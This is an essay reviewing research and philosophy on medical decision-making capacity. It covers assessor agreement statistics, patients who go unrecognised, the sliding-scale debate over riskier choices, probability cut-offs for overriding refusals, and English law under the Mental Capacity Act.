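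Later reviews give somewhat lower figures. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) covers 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. About 26 percent of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8 percent of healthy older people. Clinicians recognised 42 percent of the patients who lacked it, a figure that *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) traces to eight studies. When clinicians judged that a patient lacked capacity, they were usually right. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) combines 58 studies and reports that 34 percent of medical patients and 45 percent of psychiatric patients lacked capacity.

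Estimates of how many psychiatric inpatients lack capacity vary widely. Okai, Owen and colleagues (2007), in *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, found studies in which 10 to 95 percent of inpatients lacked capacity, with a median of 29 percent. Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, reviewed 20 later studies, and the range was still 10 to 87 percent. Some of this variation reflects real differences between patients, since about 76 percent of involuntary patients had low capacity to decide about their current treatment, compared with 30 percent of voluntary patients. But much of it comes from how researchers define and measure capacity.

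### Agreement beyond chance

Two assessors who think nearly everyone has capacity will agree most of the time, even if neither can tell who lacks it. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two assessors agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, anything above 0.8 is almost perfect, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate and below 0.2 is slight.

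Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, had two researchers interview the same 55 patients separately, one to seven days apart. Their published totals imply these results:

| | Second interviewer: lacks capacity | Second interviewer: has capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interviewer: lacks capacity | 22 | 2 | 24 |
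| First interviewer: has capacity | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 55 |

The interviewers agreed about 50 of the 55 patients, or 91 percent. If they had assigned the same numbers of findings to patients at random, they would have agreed that a patient lacked capacity about 10.9 times (24 × 25 ÷ 55) and that a patient had it about 16.9 times (31 × 30 ÷ 55), for a total of 27.8 agreements by chance. Kappa is the number of agreements beyond chance divided by the maximum possible number beyond chance: (50 − 27.8) ÷ (55 − 27.8) = 0.82.

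*Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* (Sugano, Okuyama and colleagues, 2015) reports on 114 people in Japan who were having their first chemotherapy for blood cancer. Psychiatrists judged 28 of them to be less than fully competent. The patients' own doctors identified three of the 28 and nobody else. The doctors and psychiatrists therefore agreed about 78 percent of the patients, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.15 when calculated from these counts.

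### How far assessors agree

Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease*, showed five doctors experienced in assessing people with dementia videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. The doctors' judgments of capacity agreed 98 percent of the time for the healthy people, but only 56 percent of the time for the patients. The kappa for the patients was 0.14, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Because the doctors all watched the same interviews, day-to-day changes in the patients' condition can't explain their disagreement.

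Other studies of Alzheimer's disease have found better agreement between assessors, though still not good agreement. When five experienced psychiatrists judged capacity from 555 videotaped interviews about taking part in research, the kappa for the group was between 0.40 and 0.45. Some pairs of psychiatrists agreed fairly well (0.64) and others hardly at all (0.17).

Structured interviews with psychiatric patients look much more reliable. Okai and colleagues found five studies in which assessors used the same interview to decide whether patients had capacity, and the median kappa for agreement was 0.81. Six other studies compared researchers' structured assessments with the views of the patients' own clinicians. The median kappa in those studies was 0.45, and in every study the clinicians found fewer patients incapable.

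Some of the highest agreement figures come from easy tests. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time* (2015), psychiatrists who interviewed patients jointly reached a kappa above 0.946, which shows that they could score the same conversation in the same way. Cairns and colleagues used a harder test, in which each interviewer saw the patient separately on a different day. This is closer to how a hospital gets a second opinion, but only 55 of the 127 patients they approached completed both interviews.

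The type of patient probably explains much of the gap between kappas of 0.14 and 0.82. Many people with mild Alzheimer's disease have borderline capacity, while newly admitted psychiatric patients more often clearly have it or clearly lack it. In a study of 40 medical inpatients, the patients the assessors disagreed about had test scores between those of the clearly capable and the clearly incapable. A high average kappa is therefore weak evidence that assessors agree about borderline patients, for whom doctors most need a reliable assessment.

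Cairns and colleagues also asked four senior clinicians to judge transcripts of the interviews, then brought everyone together to discuss the disagreements. Most of these concerned reasoning and appreciation. Lenient assessors accepted some sensible answers, or a glimpse of insight, as evidence that the patient had the ability, while strict ones thought any significant inconsistency showed that the patient lacked it.

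Doctors also disagree about written cases, even though they all read the same facts. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (2022) gave one description of a patient to 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States. Sixty-nine said the patient had no capacity, 31 said she had full capacity, and the rest said her capacity was diminished. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance, so national law or medical culture probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

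### Who goes unnoticed

None of the 28 patients in Sugano's study had refused the chemotherapy their doctors recommended, which is probably one reason the doctors missed 25 of them. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009) note that busy clinicians often presume capacity unless the patient refuses treatment or is obviously confused or mentally disordered.

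Refusal of treatment is a reasonable prompt for a capacity assessment. In five of the studies that Okai and colleagues reviewed, patients who refused treatment were more likely to lack capacity than those who accepted it. But some of that difference may come from the assessors. Even the senior clinicians in Cairns's study thought they had probably leaned towards finding capacity when a patient made the "correct" decision.

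A patient's agreement is not evidence of capacity. In one study of people who had voluntarily entered a psychiatric hospital, as many as half had significant impairments. If nobody notices, such patients may miss the legal safeguards for people who can't decide for themselves. Okai and colleagues cite *HL v United Kingdom*, which concerned a man with an intellectual disability who lacked capacity and was kept in hospital informally. The European Court of Human Rights held that the hospital stay had unlawfully deprived him of his liberty because it lacked the required safeguards.

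Barstow and colleagues advise doctors to consider a formal assessment when a patient readily agrees to a risky procedure without discussing it, as well as when a patient refuses something clearly beneficial. This is sensible advice, but many hospitals are far from following it. *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity* (2025) reports that staff at one London centre had recorded a capacity assessment for only 34.9 percent of acute psychiatric admissions, although they may have done others without recording them.

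Selective assessment also distorts the statistics. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* (2013), which draws on the records of more than 17,000 patients in South London, reports a fall in the share found to lack capacity around the time the Mental Capacity Act came into force. This may be because staff had previously assessed only the obvious cases and then began to assess patients more routinely, not because the patients had changed.

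### What reduces error

The best evidence favours structured instruments with questions about the patient's own decision. Sessums and colleagues recommend the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE), which is free and takes less than half an hour. Their pooled figures suggest that if 26 of 100 medical inpatients lack capacity, doctors using their own judgement would identify about 11 of them and wrongly flag about four of the other patients. Doctors using the ACE would identify about 21 and wrongly flag about seven. These estimates are uncertain and come from different groups of patients, but the improvement is large.

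Some questionnaires do not help. Fassassi and colleagues tested the Silberfeld questionnaire, which their Swiss hospital recommended, on 157 medical patients. It identified only five of the 14 patients whom a senior psychiatrist judged incapable, and wrongly flagged 12 others. General tests of memory and thinking are no substitute for a capacity assessment. One patient scored 29 out of 30 on the widely used Mini-Mental State Examination but was refusing investigation of a breast tumour because of a delusion. Sessums and colleagues found this test informative only when the score was very high or very low.

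In the same Swiss study, junior doctors identified five of the 14, nurses seven and senior doctors eight. The paper reports that the majority view of the three groups identified 11, but this is hard to reconcile with the individual scores, because a majority on 11 patients requires at least 22 correct answers and the groups gave only 20 in total. More usefully, team members disagreed about 22 patients, and the psychiatrist found that half of these patients lacked capacity. Disagreement on the ward is therefore a good reason to ask for a specialist's opinion.

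Clinicians may also agree more when they know the patient's history. In Cairns's study, the senior clinicians' average kappa was 0.60 when they had only the transcript and 0.84 when they also had a 200-word summary of why the patient was in hospital, their psychiatric history and any risk of harm. But the clinicians always judged the transcripts without summaries first, and the two sets came from different interviewers, so practice or clearer interviews could account for some of the improvement.

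There is less evidence that training helps. Cartwright, Indranoi and colleagues (2026), in *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, surveyed 71 American doctors in specialist training. More than half assessed capacity at least weekly, and 44 percent had never been trained to do it. After a one-hour class, average confidence rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of 5. The researchers did not test whether the doctors' assessments became more accurate. A doctor who is more confident but no more accurate could be worse than one who asks for help.

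The result of a capacity assessment can depend on how information is presented and how many decisions the assessment covers. Patients with schizophrenia in the MacArthur study understood more when researchers repeated the information in short pieces. But in one study that Marcó-García and colleagues describe, the share of patients who could not express a choice between two medications and no treatment rose from about 25 percent to 37.5 percent when they received more information. Across their review, 25 to 43 percent of patients lacked capacity when researchers assessed one decision at a time, compared with 69 percent when one assessment covered two decisions.

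The timing of an assessment can make an even bigger difference. In another study in the same review, 24.3 percent of patients lacked capacity at admission, but only 5.4 percent did at follow-up. The patients had probably improved with treatment, so the first assessments were not necessarily wrong. But a hospital that relied on them weeks later would be wrong about most of the people it had found incapable.

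### Checking one judgement against another

All these figures for "missed" incapacity depend on another assessor's judgement. In the review by Sessums and colleagues, the reference standard was an evaluation by a forensic or expert psychiatrist, according to NEJM's summary. In Fassassi's study it was a single psychiatrist. No laboratory test can establish capacity, and the outcome of a decision doesn't show whether the patient had it, since someone who refuses surgery and dies may still have had capacity.

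Doctors may therefore miss fewer incapable patients than the studies suggest. Okai and colleagues acknowledge that formal assessments might find too many patients incapable, in which case clinicians would have been right about some of the patients they appeared to miss. Half of the 28 patients in Sugano's study were only one step below full competence on a five-level scale, and a court might well have found many of them capable. The results from the medical wards, where clinical teams overlooked 38 of 50 patients, are harder to explain this way, but they also depend on where the researchers set the threshold for incapacity.

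The number of patients found to lack capacity can depend heavily on the cut-off. Marcó-García and colleagues describe a sample of 215 psychiatric inpatients in which 1.9 percent (about four people) lacked capacity by a very low cut-off on the MacCAT-T, and 34.9 percent (75 people) by the criteria in Irish law. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* (2001) reports that 31 of 37 patients failed on at least one ability when the cut-offs came from healthy people's scores, compared with 23 when they came from experts' judgements.

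Some researchers build the reference standard from unanimous opinions, so a method can score well without being any use for difficult cases. For *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (2026), three clinicians reviewed 2,000 hospital records. The researchers excluded cases from their accuracy tests if the clinicians disagreed or the records were unclear.

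Capacity assessments do measure something real, since patients whom assessors find incapable have, on average, markedly worse symptoms and lower scores on cognitive tests. This shows that assessors can roughly rank patients by impairment, but not how impaired someone must be before doctors may override their choice, which is partly a question about values.

### Relying on one assessment

In Cairns's study, 27 patients lacked capacity according to at least one of the two interviewers, and the interviewers disagreed about five of them. These interviewers were about as reliable as assessors get. So even under good conditions, nearly one in five of the patients who might have lost the right to decide would have kept it if a different person had assessed them. The share could be much higher among people with mild dementia.

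A single assessment is enough when the patient is unconscious or plainly lucid. If the patient is near the borderline, the hospital should treat the first finding as provisional. If the decision can also wait, a second assessor should see the patient on another day and reach a conclusion before reading the first assessor's. The ACE's instructions already call for an independent assessment when a finding of incapacity would rest only on depression or delusion, and they tell assessors who remain uncertain to err on the side of capacity.

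Requiring two assessors to agree before doctors override a refusal would protect some capable patients but leave some incapable ones to make harmful choices. In Cairns's sample, this rule would have reduced the number found incapable from 24 or 25 to 22. It would not correct a bias that both assessors share, or identify patients whom nobody thinks of assessing. A hospital that assessed only people who refused treatment would miss all of Sugano's 28, even if two psychiatrists assessed every refusal.

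## Whether riskier choices demand more capacity

Many doctors and judges expect more capacity from a patient who makes a dangerous choice than from one who makes a safe choice. Philosophers call this the sliding scale. It leads to an asymmetry in which the same patient can, at the same time, be capable of accepting an operation and incapable of refusing it. Most critics of the scale think danger should affect how sure an assessor needs to be about the patient's abilities, but not what abilities the patient needs.

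The level of risk can change the result of an assessment. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists who see patients on general hospital wards, describes a woman with anorexia who also had trouble swallowing. One assessor found she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, a psychiatrist found she had capacity. Several psychiatrists in the study said they raise the threshold for capacity as the risk rises.

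### Where the sliding scale came from

The President's Commission, which rejected the reasonable-outcome test in 1982, also endorsed a sliding scale. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023), in *Risk and Capacity*, quote the Commission's view that, when little is at stake, the level of capacity required "may be appropriately reduced". A patient might then be able to decide about a minor medicine but not about the amputation of a gangrenous limb. The Commission added that minor decisions may also need less scrutiny. This is a separate idea, because an assessor can examine a patient's capacity more carefully without requiring a higher level of it, but the Commission did not choose between the two.

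In papers from 1984 and 1985, the ethicist James Drane turned the sliding scale into three standards. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence*, summarises them roughly as follows.

| Decision | What the patient must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Accepting a treatment with small risks and large benefits | Be conscious and signal agreement, even implicitly |
| Choosing a high-risk treatment that is the only chance of recovery or survival | Understand their condition and the treatment |
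| Refusing a treatment with small risks and large benefits | Reflect critically on the choice, with "mature coping devices" |

Schöne-Seifert says that under these standards a patient with severe dementia could accept antibiotics for a urinary infection but could not refuse them. Mellgard and Gligorov report in *Complexity, not Severity* that Drane thought assent alone was also enough in an emergency, if treatment would prevent death or disability. Nearly any patient who can signal agreement would meet this lowest standard, so a hospital that followed Drane would have little reason to look for patients who agree to routine treatment without understanding it.

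The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had both worked on the Commission's report, gave the scale its best-known defence in a 1986 article and in their book *Deciding for Others*. They argued that a test of capacity has to balance self-determination against well-being. People lose decisions they are able to make if the threshold is too high, and suffer harm from choices they can't properly make if it is too low. The second mistake gets worse as the possible harm grows, so they would raise the threshold along with the harm. They accepted that this treats refusing treatment differently from accepting it. Doctors usually recommend what is good for patients, they thought, so a refusal gives more reason to question capacity than an acceptance does.

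In *Re T*, a 1992 English case about a refused blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson similarly held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications that took a position on the question. Twenty-two supported the sliding scale, 12 supported letting risk affect only the evidence required, and seven supported neither. The most common argument for considering risk, made in 17 publications, was that it fits medical practice, the law or ordinary ways of speaking. That is weak support if the practice is mistaken. Another argument, made in 14, was that considering risk balances autonomy and welfare, but few publications explained how to strike the balance.

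The review also shows that part of the dispute is about what "capacity" means. Some authors use the word for a person's abilities and ask separately whether the person should have the final say. None of the seven publications that took this approach supported the sliding scale, while all 12 that treated the two questions as one supported it. If capacity means being entitled to decide, it is easy to see how risk could affect it. But a real disagreement remains, because both sides still have to say whether abilities that are good enough for a safe choice are good enough for a dangerous one.

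### Saying yes and saying no

Critics discuss the objection of asymmetry most. The philosopher Mark Wicclair points out that a patient deciding about an operation has to understand what will happen with and without it, whether the answer is yes or no, so it is odd that one answer should take much less ability than the other. Culver and Gert also reject the asymmetry, although they would override a severely depressed patient's refusal because they think it irrational. They regard competence as a property of the person, which can't depend on the answer the person gives.

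Some defenders reply that accepting and refusing are different decisions. Mellgard and Gligorov suggest that a patient who refuses dialysis has to understand how she would die, while one who accepts it has to understand what life on dialysis would be like. They add that refusing might mean giving up a long-held preference for staying alive, which could take more mental effort than acting on it. This reply doesn't work very well. A patient who accepts dialysis without realising that the alternative is death has missed the reason for having it. And a Jehovah's Witness would have to revise lifelong values to accept a transfusion, so by the same reasoning acceptance would be the harder choice.

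Ian Wilks, another philosopher, defends the asymmetry with the example of a mediocre acrobat, who might be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one, although the chance of falling is the same. Wilks concludes that competence depends on risk as well as skill. Rob Lawlor (2016) borrows a comedy routine in which an inquisition offers people "cake or death". He thinks someone might have enough ability to choose cake but not death, because the threshold would be higher for death while the person's abilities stayed the same.

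In *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, Pugh (2024) gives a good answer to the acrobat example. Avoiding injury is part of being good at tightrope walking, but avoiding harm can't be part of capacity, because medical ethics allows capable patients to make decisions that harm them. Schöne-Seifert adds that a fairer comparison would be with the acrobat's decision to go up without a net, since someone with terrible balance might understand the danger perfectly.

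"Cake or death" is harder to dismiss, because almost anyone would question a person who chose death. One explanation is that hardly anybody who understood the offer would choose death, so choosing it suggests that the person may have misunderstood. Pugh would accept a choice of cake after a basic check but investigate a choice of death as thoroughly as possible. If the person knew exactly what he was choosing, and why, it is no longer obvious that he needed more ability than the people who chose cake.

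Govert den Hartogh supports a sliding scale and shows how it can avoid the asymmetry. He agrees that a refusal can give doctors a reason to test capacity when an acceptance would not. But a patient who fails the test lacks the capacity to accept as well as to refuse. If a patient refuses surgery, fails the test and then says yes, that consent is not valid. The surgeon may still operate, but somebody else has to authorise it or the law has to allow it on other grounds. This seems right. Hospitals would still check refusals more often than acceptances, but the fault is in how they choose whom to test rather than in the standard they apply.

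### Risk and difficulty

Wicclair suspects that dangerous decisions seem to require more capacity because they are often more difficult. A decision about brain surgery usually involves more facts and uncertainty than one about antibiotics, and everyone agrees that a harder decision takes more ability. If difficulty explained the whole difference, a standard for capacity would not need to mention risk.

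But some dangerous decisions are simple. Mellgard and Gligorov note that the risks and benefits of removing an appendix may be easy to understand because the choice is between life and death. Choosing between two chemotherapies with similar side effects and limited benefits can be very complicated, even if refusing both would do little harm. Berens and Kim found seven publications that made this point, some by opponents of the sliding scale.

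Mellgard and Gligorov conclude that assessors should ignore how serious a decision is and adjust the threshold for capacity only according to how complex the decision is for the particular patient. Early Alzheimer's disease mainly affects the ability to learn new information. A woman who has had diabetes for years might therefore still be able to decide about her diabetes treatment, but not about treatment for a newly diagnosed illness. She might be able to choose a relative to make decisions for her, because that choice depends on long-held values. Comparing four treatments with different odds would be much harder.

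Scott Kim and his colleagues found a similar pattern among people with Alzheimer's disease. Many more could appoint someone to decide for them than could consent to a trial that involved sham surgery. Mellgard and Gligorov acknowledge that appointing a proxy may be an easier task, or that the psychiatrists may have judged it more leniently because it seemed harmless.

The proposal is a useful guide to where doctors should expect trouble in an assessment and what might help, such as offering two options at a time or writing them down. But it may not be a sliding scale. Although a harder decision takes more ability to make, the patient still only has to be able to make it. Schöne-Seifert doubts that complexity often matters even in this way. Patients don't need to know how a spinal fusion works, only how likely it is to help and what could go wrong, and she thinks it is the doctor's job to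 explain that in ordinary language.

Scaling by complexity also gives no extra protection to patients who face simple but deadly choices. "You will probably die this week without the operation" is easy to understand, so a patient who barely understood it would face the same test as someone refusing a flu jab.

### Paternalism in the definition

Wicclair objects that the sliding scale lets doctors satisfy the rule against hard paternalism by definition. If they can raise the threshold for capacity until a patient who makes a dangerous refusal falls below it, they will never count as overriding a capable patient.

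Elyn Saks objects that the sliding scale sets the highest threshold for choices with bad consequences but leaves the assessor to judge which consequences are bad. Patients with unusual values therefore face the hardest test. A doctor may think refusing a blood transfusion is the dangerous option, while a Jehovah's Witness thinks accepting it is. Saks later allowed that risk might count for "extremely consequential" decisions but kept her general objection.

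Brock answered that a bad outcome is never enough for a finding of incapacity. The assessor must also find something wrong with how the patient understands or reasons, so the sliding scale does not bring back the reasonable-outcome test. Den Hartogh argues that a single fixed threshold could be more paternalistic than a sliding one. He thinks hospitals that could not use risk to decide when to assess competence would have to assess every patient, including those whose competence they had no reason to doubt.

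Brock's answer is reassuring only if ordinary adults can meet the highest standard, and it isn't clear that they could meet Drane's. Many healthy people lack "mature coping devices", and doctors don't check for them before letting someone refuse a statin. Schöne-Seifert argues that a capacity test should never demand more than an ordinary person can do, because ordinary people are entitled to run their own lives. A sliding scale with this limit would still be paternalistic towards people just below the top threshold, but it could not be used to overrule a lucid adult only because their choice was alarming.

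Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker, whose 2022 paper Pugh discusses, reject the sliding scale and call risk-related standards of competence "a nonsense". The scale uses the risk of a choice to set the level of decision-making ability required, but they argue that there is no rational way to convert one into the other. A 5 percent risk of death, for example, does not correspond to any particular score for understanding.

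In *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Kim and Berens (2023) answer critics by arguing that a threshold that rises with risk is coherent, avoids paternalism and best serves the purpose of finding out who has capacity. But the conversion problem is serious for anyone who wants risk to determine how much ability a patient needs. It is much easier to say how certain an assessor needs to be at a given level of risk, because people weigh harms against probabilities all the time.

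### Requiring more evidence instead

Joseph DeMarco defended this alternative, the evidence view, in 2002. He would keep the required level of ability fixed and ask for clearer evidence of it when the risk is greater. Schöne-Seifert quotes him as saying that paternalism is "too controversial to be buried in a concept of competence". Berens and Kim found that every publication that supported only the evidence view dated from 1990 or later, and that none of the critics of risk-sensitive assessment attacked that view.

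One defence of risk-related standards, given in *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone*, derives them from two widely accepted ideas: the presumption that patients have capacity and the standard of the reasonable person. The argument seems to be that a choice few reasonable people would make is some evidence against the presumption, so the assessor should look further before relying on it. This avoids any appeal to the patient's welfare, though it could easily become an excuse for doubting the capacity of anyone unconventional.

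Wilks thinks the evidence view is the sliding scale under another name. He says a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard, whatever she calls it. Pugh replies that the teacher must first decide what it means to have learnt the material. If a student passes an easy exam without having learnt it, the exam has produced a wrong result. In the same way, a hospital can have a fixed idea of who is able to decide and then choose how many mistakes of each kind to risk.

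The two views can be hard to tell apart in practice, and scholars disagree about who holds which. Pugh treats Lawlor as a defender of higher thresholds for riskier choices, while Berens and Kim list him under the evidence view. The difference shows up when there is little doubt about the patient's abilities. Suppose three careful assessments all show that a man with mild dementia has modest but adequate abilities. On the evidence view, he may refuse a life-saving operation as well as a vitamin pill, provided the two decisions are equally difficult. On the sliding scale, he may still lack the capacity to refuse the operation, even if further assessments confirm the result.

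### A cut-off for overriding a refusal

Pugh describes a short argument by the philosopher Thomas Douglas for letting risk affect the test for capacity. An assessor can err by respecting the choice of a patient who lacks capacity or by overriding the choice of one who has it. When a patient refuses a beneficial treatment, the first error leaves someone who couldn't properly decide without it. The same error does little damage when the patient accepts the treatment, because they get it anyway. Douglas therefore thinks the test should be more demanding for refusals.

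A simple illustrative calculation, not Douglas's own, makes the argument more exact. Let p be the probability that the patient lacks capacity, given everything the assessor knows. Let Co be how bad it is to wrongly override a capable patient, and Cd how bad it is to wrongly defer to an incapable one.

- If the doctors override the refusal, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Co.
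- If they defer to it, they are wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × Cd.

Overriding has the lower expected cost when p × Cd is greater than (1 − p) × Co. Rearranged, this means that the doctors should override when

p > Co / (Co + Cd).

Suppose a woman with mild dementia refuses antibiotics for a life-threatening infection, and wrongly deferring to her would be nine times as bad as wrongly overriding her. The doctors should override her refusal if the chance that she lacks capacity is greater than 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. Now suppose she refuses a cream for a mild rash, and wrongly deferring to her would be only a quarter as bad as wrongly overriding her. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 percent. If the doctors think there is a 30 percent chance that she lacks capacity for each decision, they should give her the antibiotics but not the cream.

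Her abilities are the same in both cases, as is the ability she needs, and only the harm a mistake would cause has changed. The formula therefore gives the results that make the sliding scale attractive without implying that danger makes anyone less capable. It also avoids the conversion problem that Pickering and his colleagues raise, because it doesn't convert an amount of harm into an amount of understanding.

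The psychiatrist's mistake in *Re C*, the case about the gangrenous foot, seems to have come partly from treating the danger of death as evidence about how well C could think. Such a danger is instead a reason to accept less certainty before overriding a patient.

The formula also shows how hard a low cut-off is to meet. In Cairns's study of psychiatric inpatients, roughly 10 percent of those who passed the first interview failed the second. This rate of disagreement between assessors is not a probability of incapacity, but it suggests that a patient like those in the study might still be close to a cut-off of 0.1 after passing one interview. A single reassuring assessment may therefore not be enough when a refusal could be fatal.

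### What the cut-off assumes

The formula requires liberty and welfare to be measured in the same units, and the answer depends almost entirely on how someone compares them. People who think nothing is worse than overriding a capable patient would set Co far higher than Cd. The cut-off would then be close to 1, and they would override a refusal only if nearly certain of incapacity. People who care mainly about survival would set the cut-off close to 0. The calculation doesn't show which of them is right.

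A riskier choice doesn't automatically lower the cut-off either. Pugh objects that Douglas counts the harm of wrongly respecting a refusal but overlooks the harm of wrongly overriding one, which can also be greater when the stakes are high. Forcing a caesarean on a capable woman is much worse than forcing a skin cream on her. If both harms become ten times as large, the cut-off stays the same.

When the stakes are higher, Pugh would improve the evidence instead of moving the cut-off. Suppose an elderly man with a broken leg refuses to return to his care home, and hospital staff worry that he is confused and depressed. An old-age psychiatrist might rule out depression, which would make the staff less likely to override him by mistake. His daughter might say that he had happily agreed to the home after long discussions, which would give staff reason to talk to him further before accepting his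 refusal. More evidence can prevent staff both from wrongly overriding him and from wrongly accepting his refusal, while moving the cut-off makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely.

The formula supports this advice too. Suppose either mistake would mean a loss of 1 unit and there is a 40 percent chance that the patient lacks capacity. The doctors should defer, with an expected loss of 0.4 units. If either mistake would mean a loss of 100 units, they should still defer, but the expected loss is 40 units. A second assessment that uses up 2 units in staff time and distress to the patient would be wasteful in the first case and probably worthwhile in the second. So the ratio between the two losses determines when to override, but how thoroughly to assess capacity first depends on their size.

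Saks's question about who defines harm also applies to the formula. The best answer is to measure both harms by the patient's own values, as far as anyone can establish them. For a lifelong Jehovah's Witness, a forced transfusion may be about as bad as death, so the cut-off should be high. This approach is less helpful for a patient with anorexia, because the assessor may be unable to tell which of her values are her own.

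A low cut-off also means overriding many capable people. If each of 100 patients has an 11 percent chance of lacking capacity, doctors using a cut-off of 0.1 would override all 100, about 89 of whom would be capable. Buchanan and Brock made a similar objection to Feinberg, who wanted a higher standard of voluntariness for more dangerous choices. They said that anyone who accepts this trade puts protection from harm ahead of some people's autonomy. They accepted that themselves, but thought that Feinberg could not because he rejected hard paternalism.

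Schöne-Seifert thinks Feinberg could defend himself in principle. If nobody can tell which patients are capable, preventing many serious harms that people didn't autonomously choose might justify a few violations of autonomy. She doubts that this applies in medicine, since an ordinary person's abilities are enough and doctors know roughly what those are. But doctors can know the standard and still be unable to tell whether a particular patient meets it, as the disagreements over mild Alzheimer's disease show. A more serious obstacle is her condition that the violations be few, which rules out a cut-off as low as 0.1 for groups in which most people are capable, at least until doctors have done what they can to identify the capable patients.

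### Risk under the Mental Capacity Act

The English statute does not mention a sliding scale. Shipsides and colleagues ask whether it allows one anyway. They distinguish three things that might increase with risk: the ability a patient needs, the evidence a court needs, and the effort an assessor puts in.

They conclude that the Act does not require more ability for riskier decisions. In 1993 the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, considered Lord Donaldson's remark and had "some difficulty" with the idea of a greater capacity. It thought a person should need to understand the relevant information only in broad terms, although some decisions involve more information than others.

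The Commission did expect courts to want stronger evidence when the consequences were grave. At the time, English judges often treated the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, as flexible. The House of Lords ended this flexibility in 2008 in *Re B*, a case about removing a child from its parents. Lady Hale held that the standard was "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", however serious the consequences. The Mental Capacity Act uses the same standard, so Shipsides and colleagues think the Act also rules out a sliding scale of evidence in court.

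In capacity cases, as in commitment hearings, the standard of proof works as a cut-off. The balance of probabilities sets it at a 0.5 probability of incapacity for every decision, which is right only if wrongly deferring to a patient is as bad as wrongly overriding one. If wrongly deferring to a refusal of life-saving treatment were nine times as bad, the right cut-off would be 0.1, but an English judge can't use it.

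Risk can still affect how much a person has to understand. Under the Act, the information relevant to a decision includes its "reasonably foreseeable consequences". Shipsides and colleagues imagine two men with similar brain injuries who want to make the same kind of speculative investment. One would stake a tiny part of his savings and has little to understand. The other would stake nearly everything, so he has to understand what his future care will cost and how he would pay for it if he lost the money. He might lack capacity where the first man has it, although the law applies the same test to both. This creates no asymmetry between accepting and refusing, because a person must understand the consequences of both.

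This reading of the Act has the same weakness as scaling by complexity. Losing one's savings has many consequences to think through, while refusing a life-saving operation may have only one that matters, death, which is easy to state. The Act's indirect allowance for risk may therefore have the least effect when the danger is most obvious.

Most capacity decisions never reach a court. Section 5 of the Act protects carers and professionals who take reasonable steps to establish whether a person has capacity and reasonably believe the person lacks it. According to Shipsides and colleagues, reasonable grounds for that belief will inevitably be easier to find in an emergency, when there is little time and treatment would save the person's life. A doctor in an emergency department may in effect be using a lower cut-off for finding incapacity than a judge could.

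Human rights law adds a duty to investigate capacity. In *Arskaya v Ukraine*, a patient with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and the doctors accepted his refusals without questioning his capacity. The European Court of Human Rights held that this breached his right to life. Shipsides and colleagues take the case to mean that doctors must spend more time and effort before relying on a patient's refusal when the risk is higher. English law is therefore now close to Pugh's position. The required level of ability and the standard of proof in court stay the same, but the investigation is more careful when more is at stake.

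### Dropping the single threshold

Fogal and Schwan think the whole debate goes wrong by trying to use one yes-or-no finding for two purposes. They describe two 40-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, who each have an infected toe and a history of moderate paranoia and mania. Partly because of the paranoia, neither believes amputation is necessary, and both refuse it. They have the same abilities and face equally complex decisions. But Hansel also has diabetes and lung disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel would probably get a treatable infection.

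Fogal and Schwan would override Hansel's refusal and respect Gretel's. Doctors using the sliding scale would do the same, but only by judging that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. Fogal and Schwan object that Hansel's diabetes doesn't make his decision any less his own. Under a fixed threshold, doctors would have to treat the two patients alike, which Fogal and Schwan also find unacceptable. They think doctors who override Hansel are weighing his autonomy against his life, and that calling him incapable hides this.

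Fogal and Schwan would replace the capacity finding with a graded measure of how autonomous a decision is. The measure would exclude risk, and researchers would have to validate it. Doctors would then openly weigh the result against the patient's welfare, the patient's values, the harm of forced treatment and fairness. Fogal and Schwan suggest that a refusal could still always stand above a certain level of autonomy, and that most adults should be able to reach that level.

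The evidence view can also treat Hansel and Gretel differently. If the doctors think there is a 30 percent chance that each lacks capacity, a cut-off of 10 percent for him and 80 percent for her gives the result Fogal and Schwan want. But this works only while the doctors are unsure. If they were certain that both patients had just enough ability, the evidence view would let Hansel keep his toe, and he would probably die. Fogal and Schwan's view would still allow the doctors to override him, because it accepts that paternalism towards a partly autonomous person is sometimes justified.

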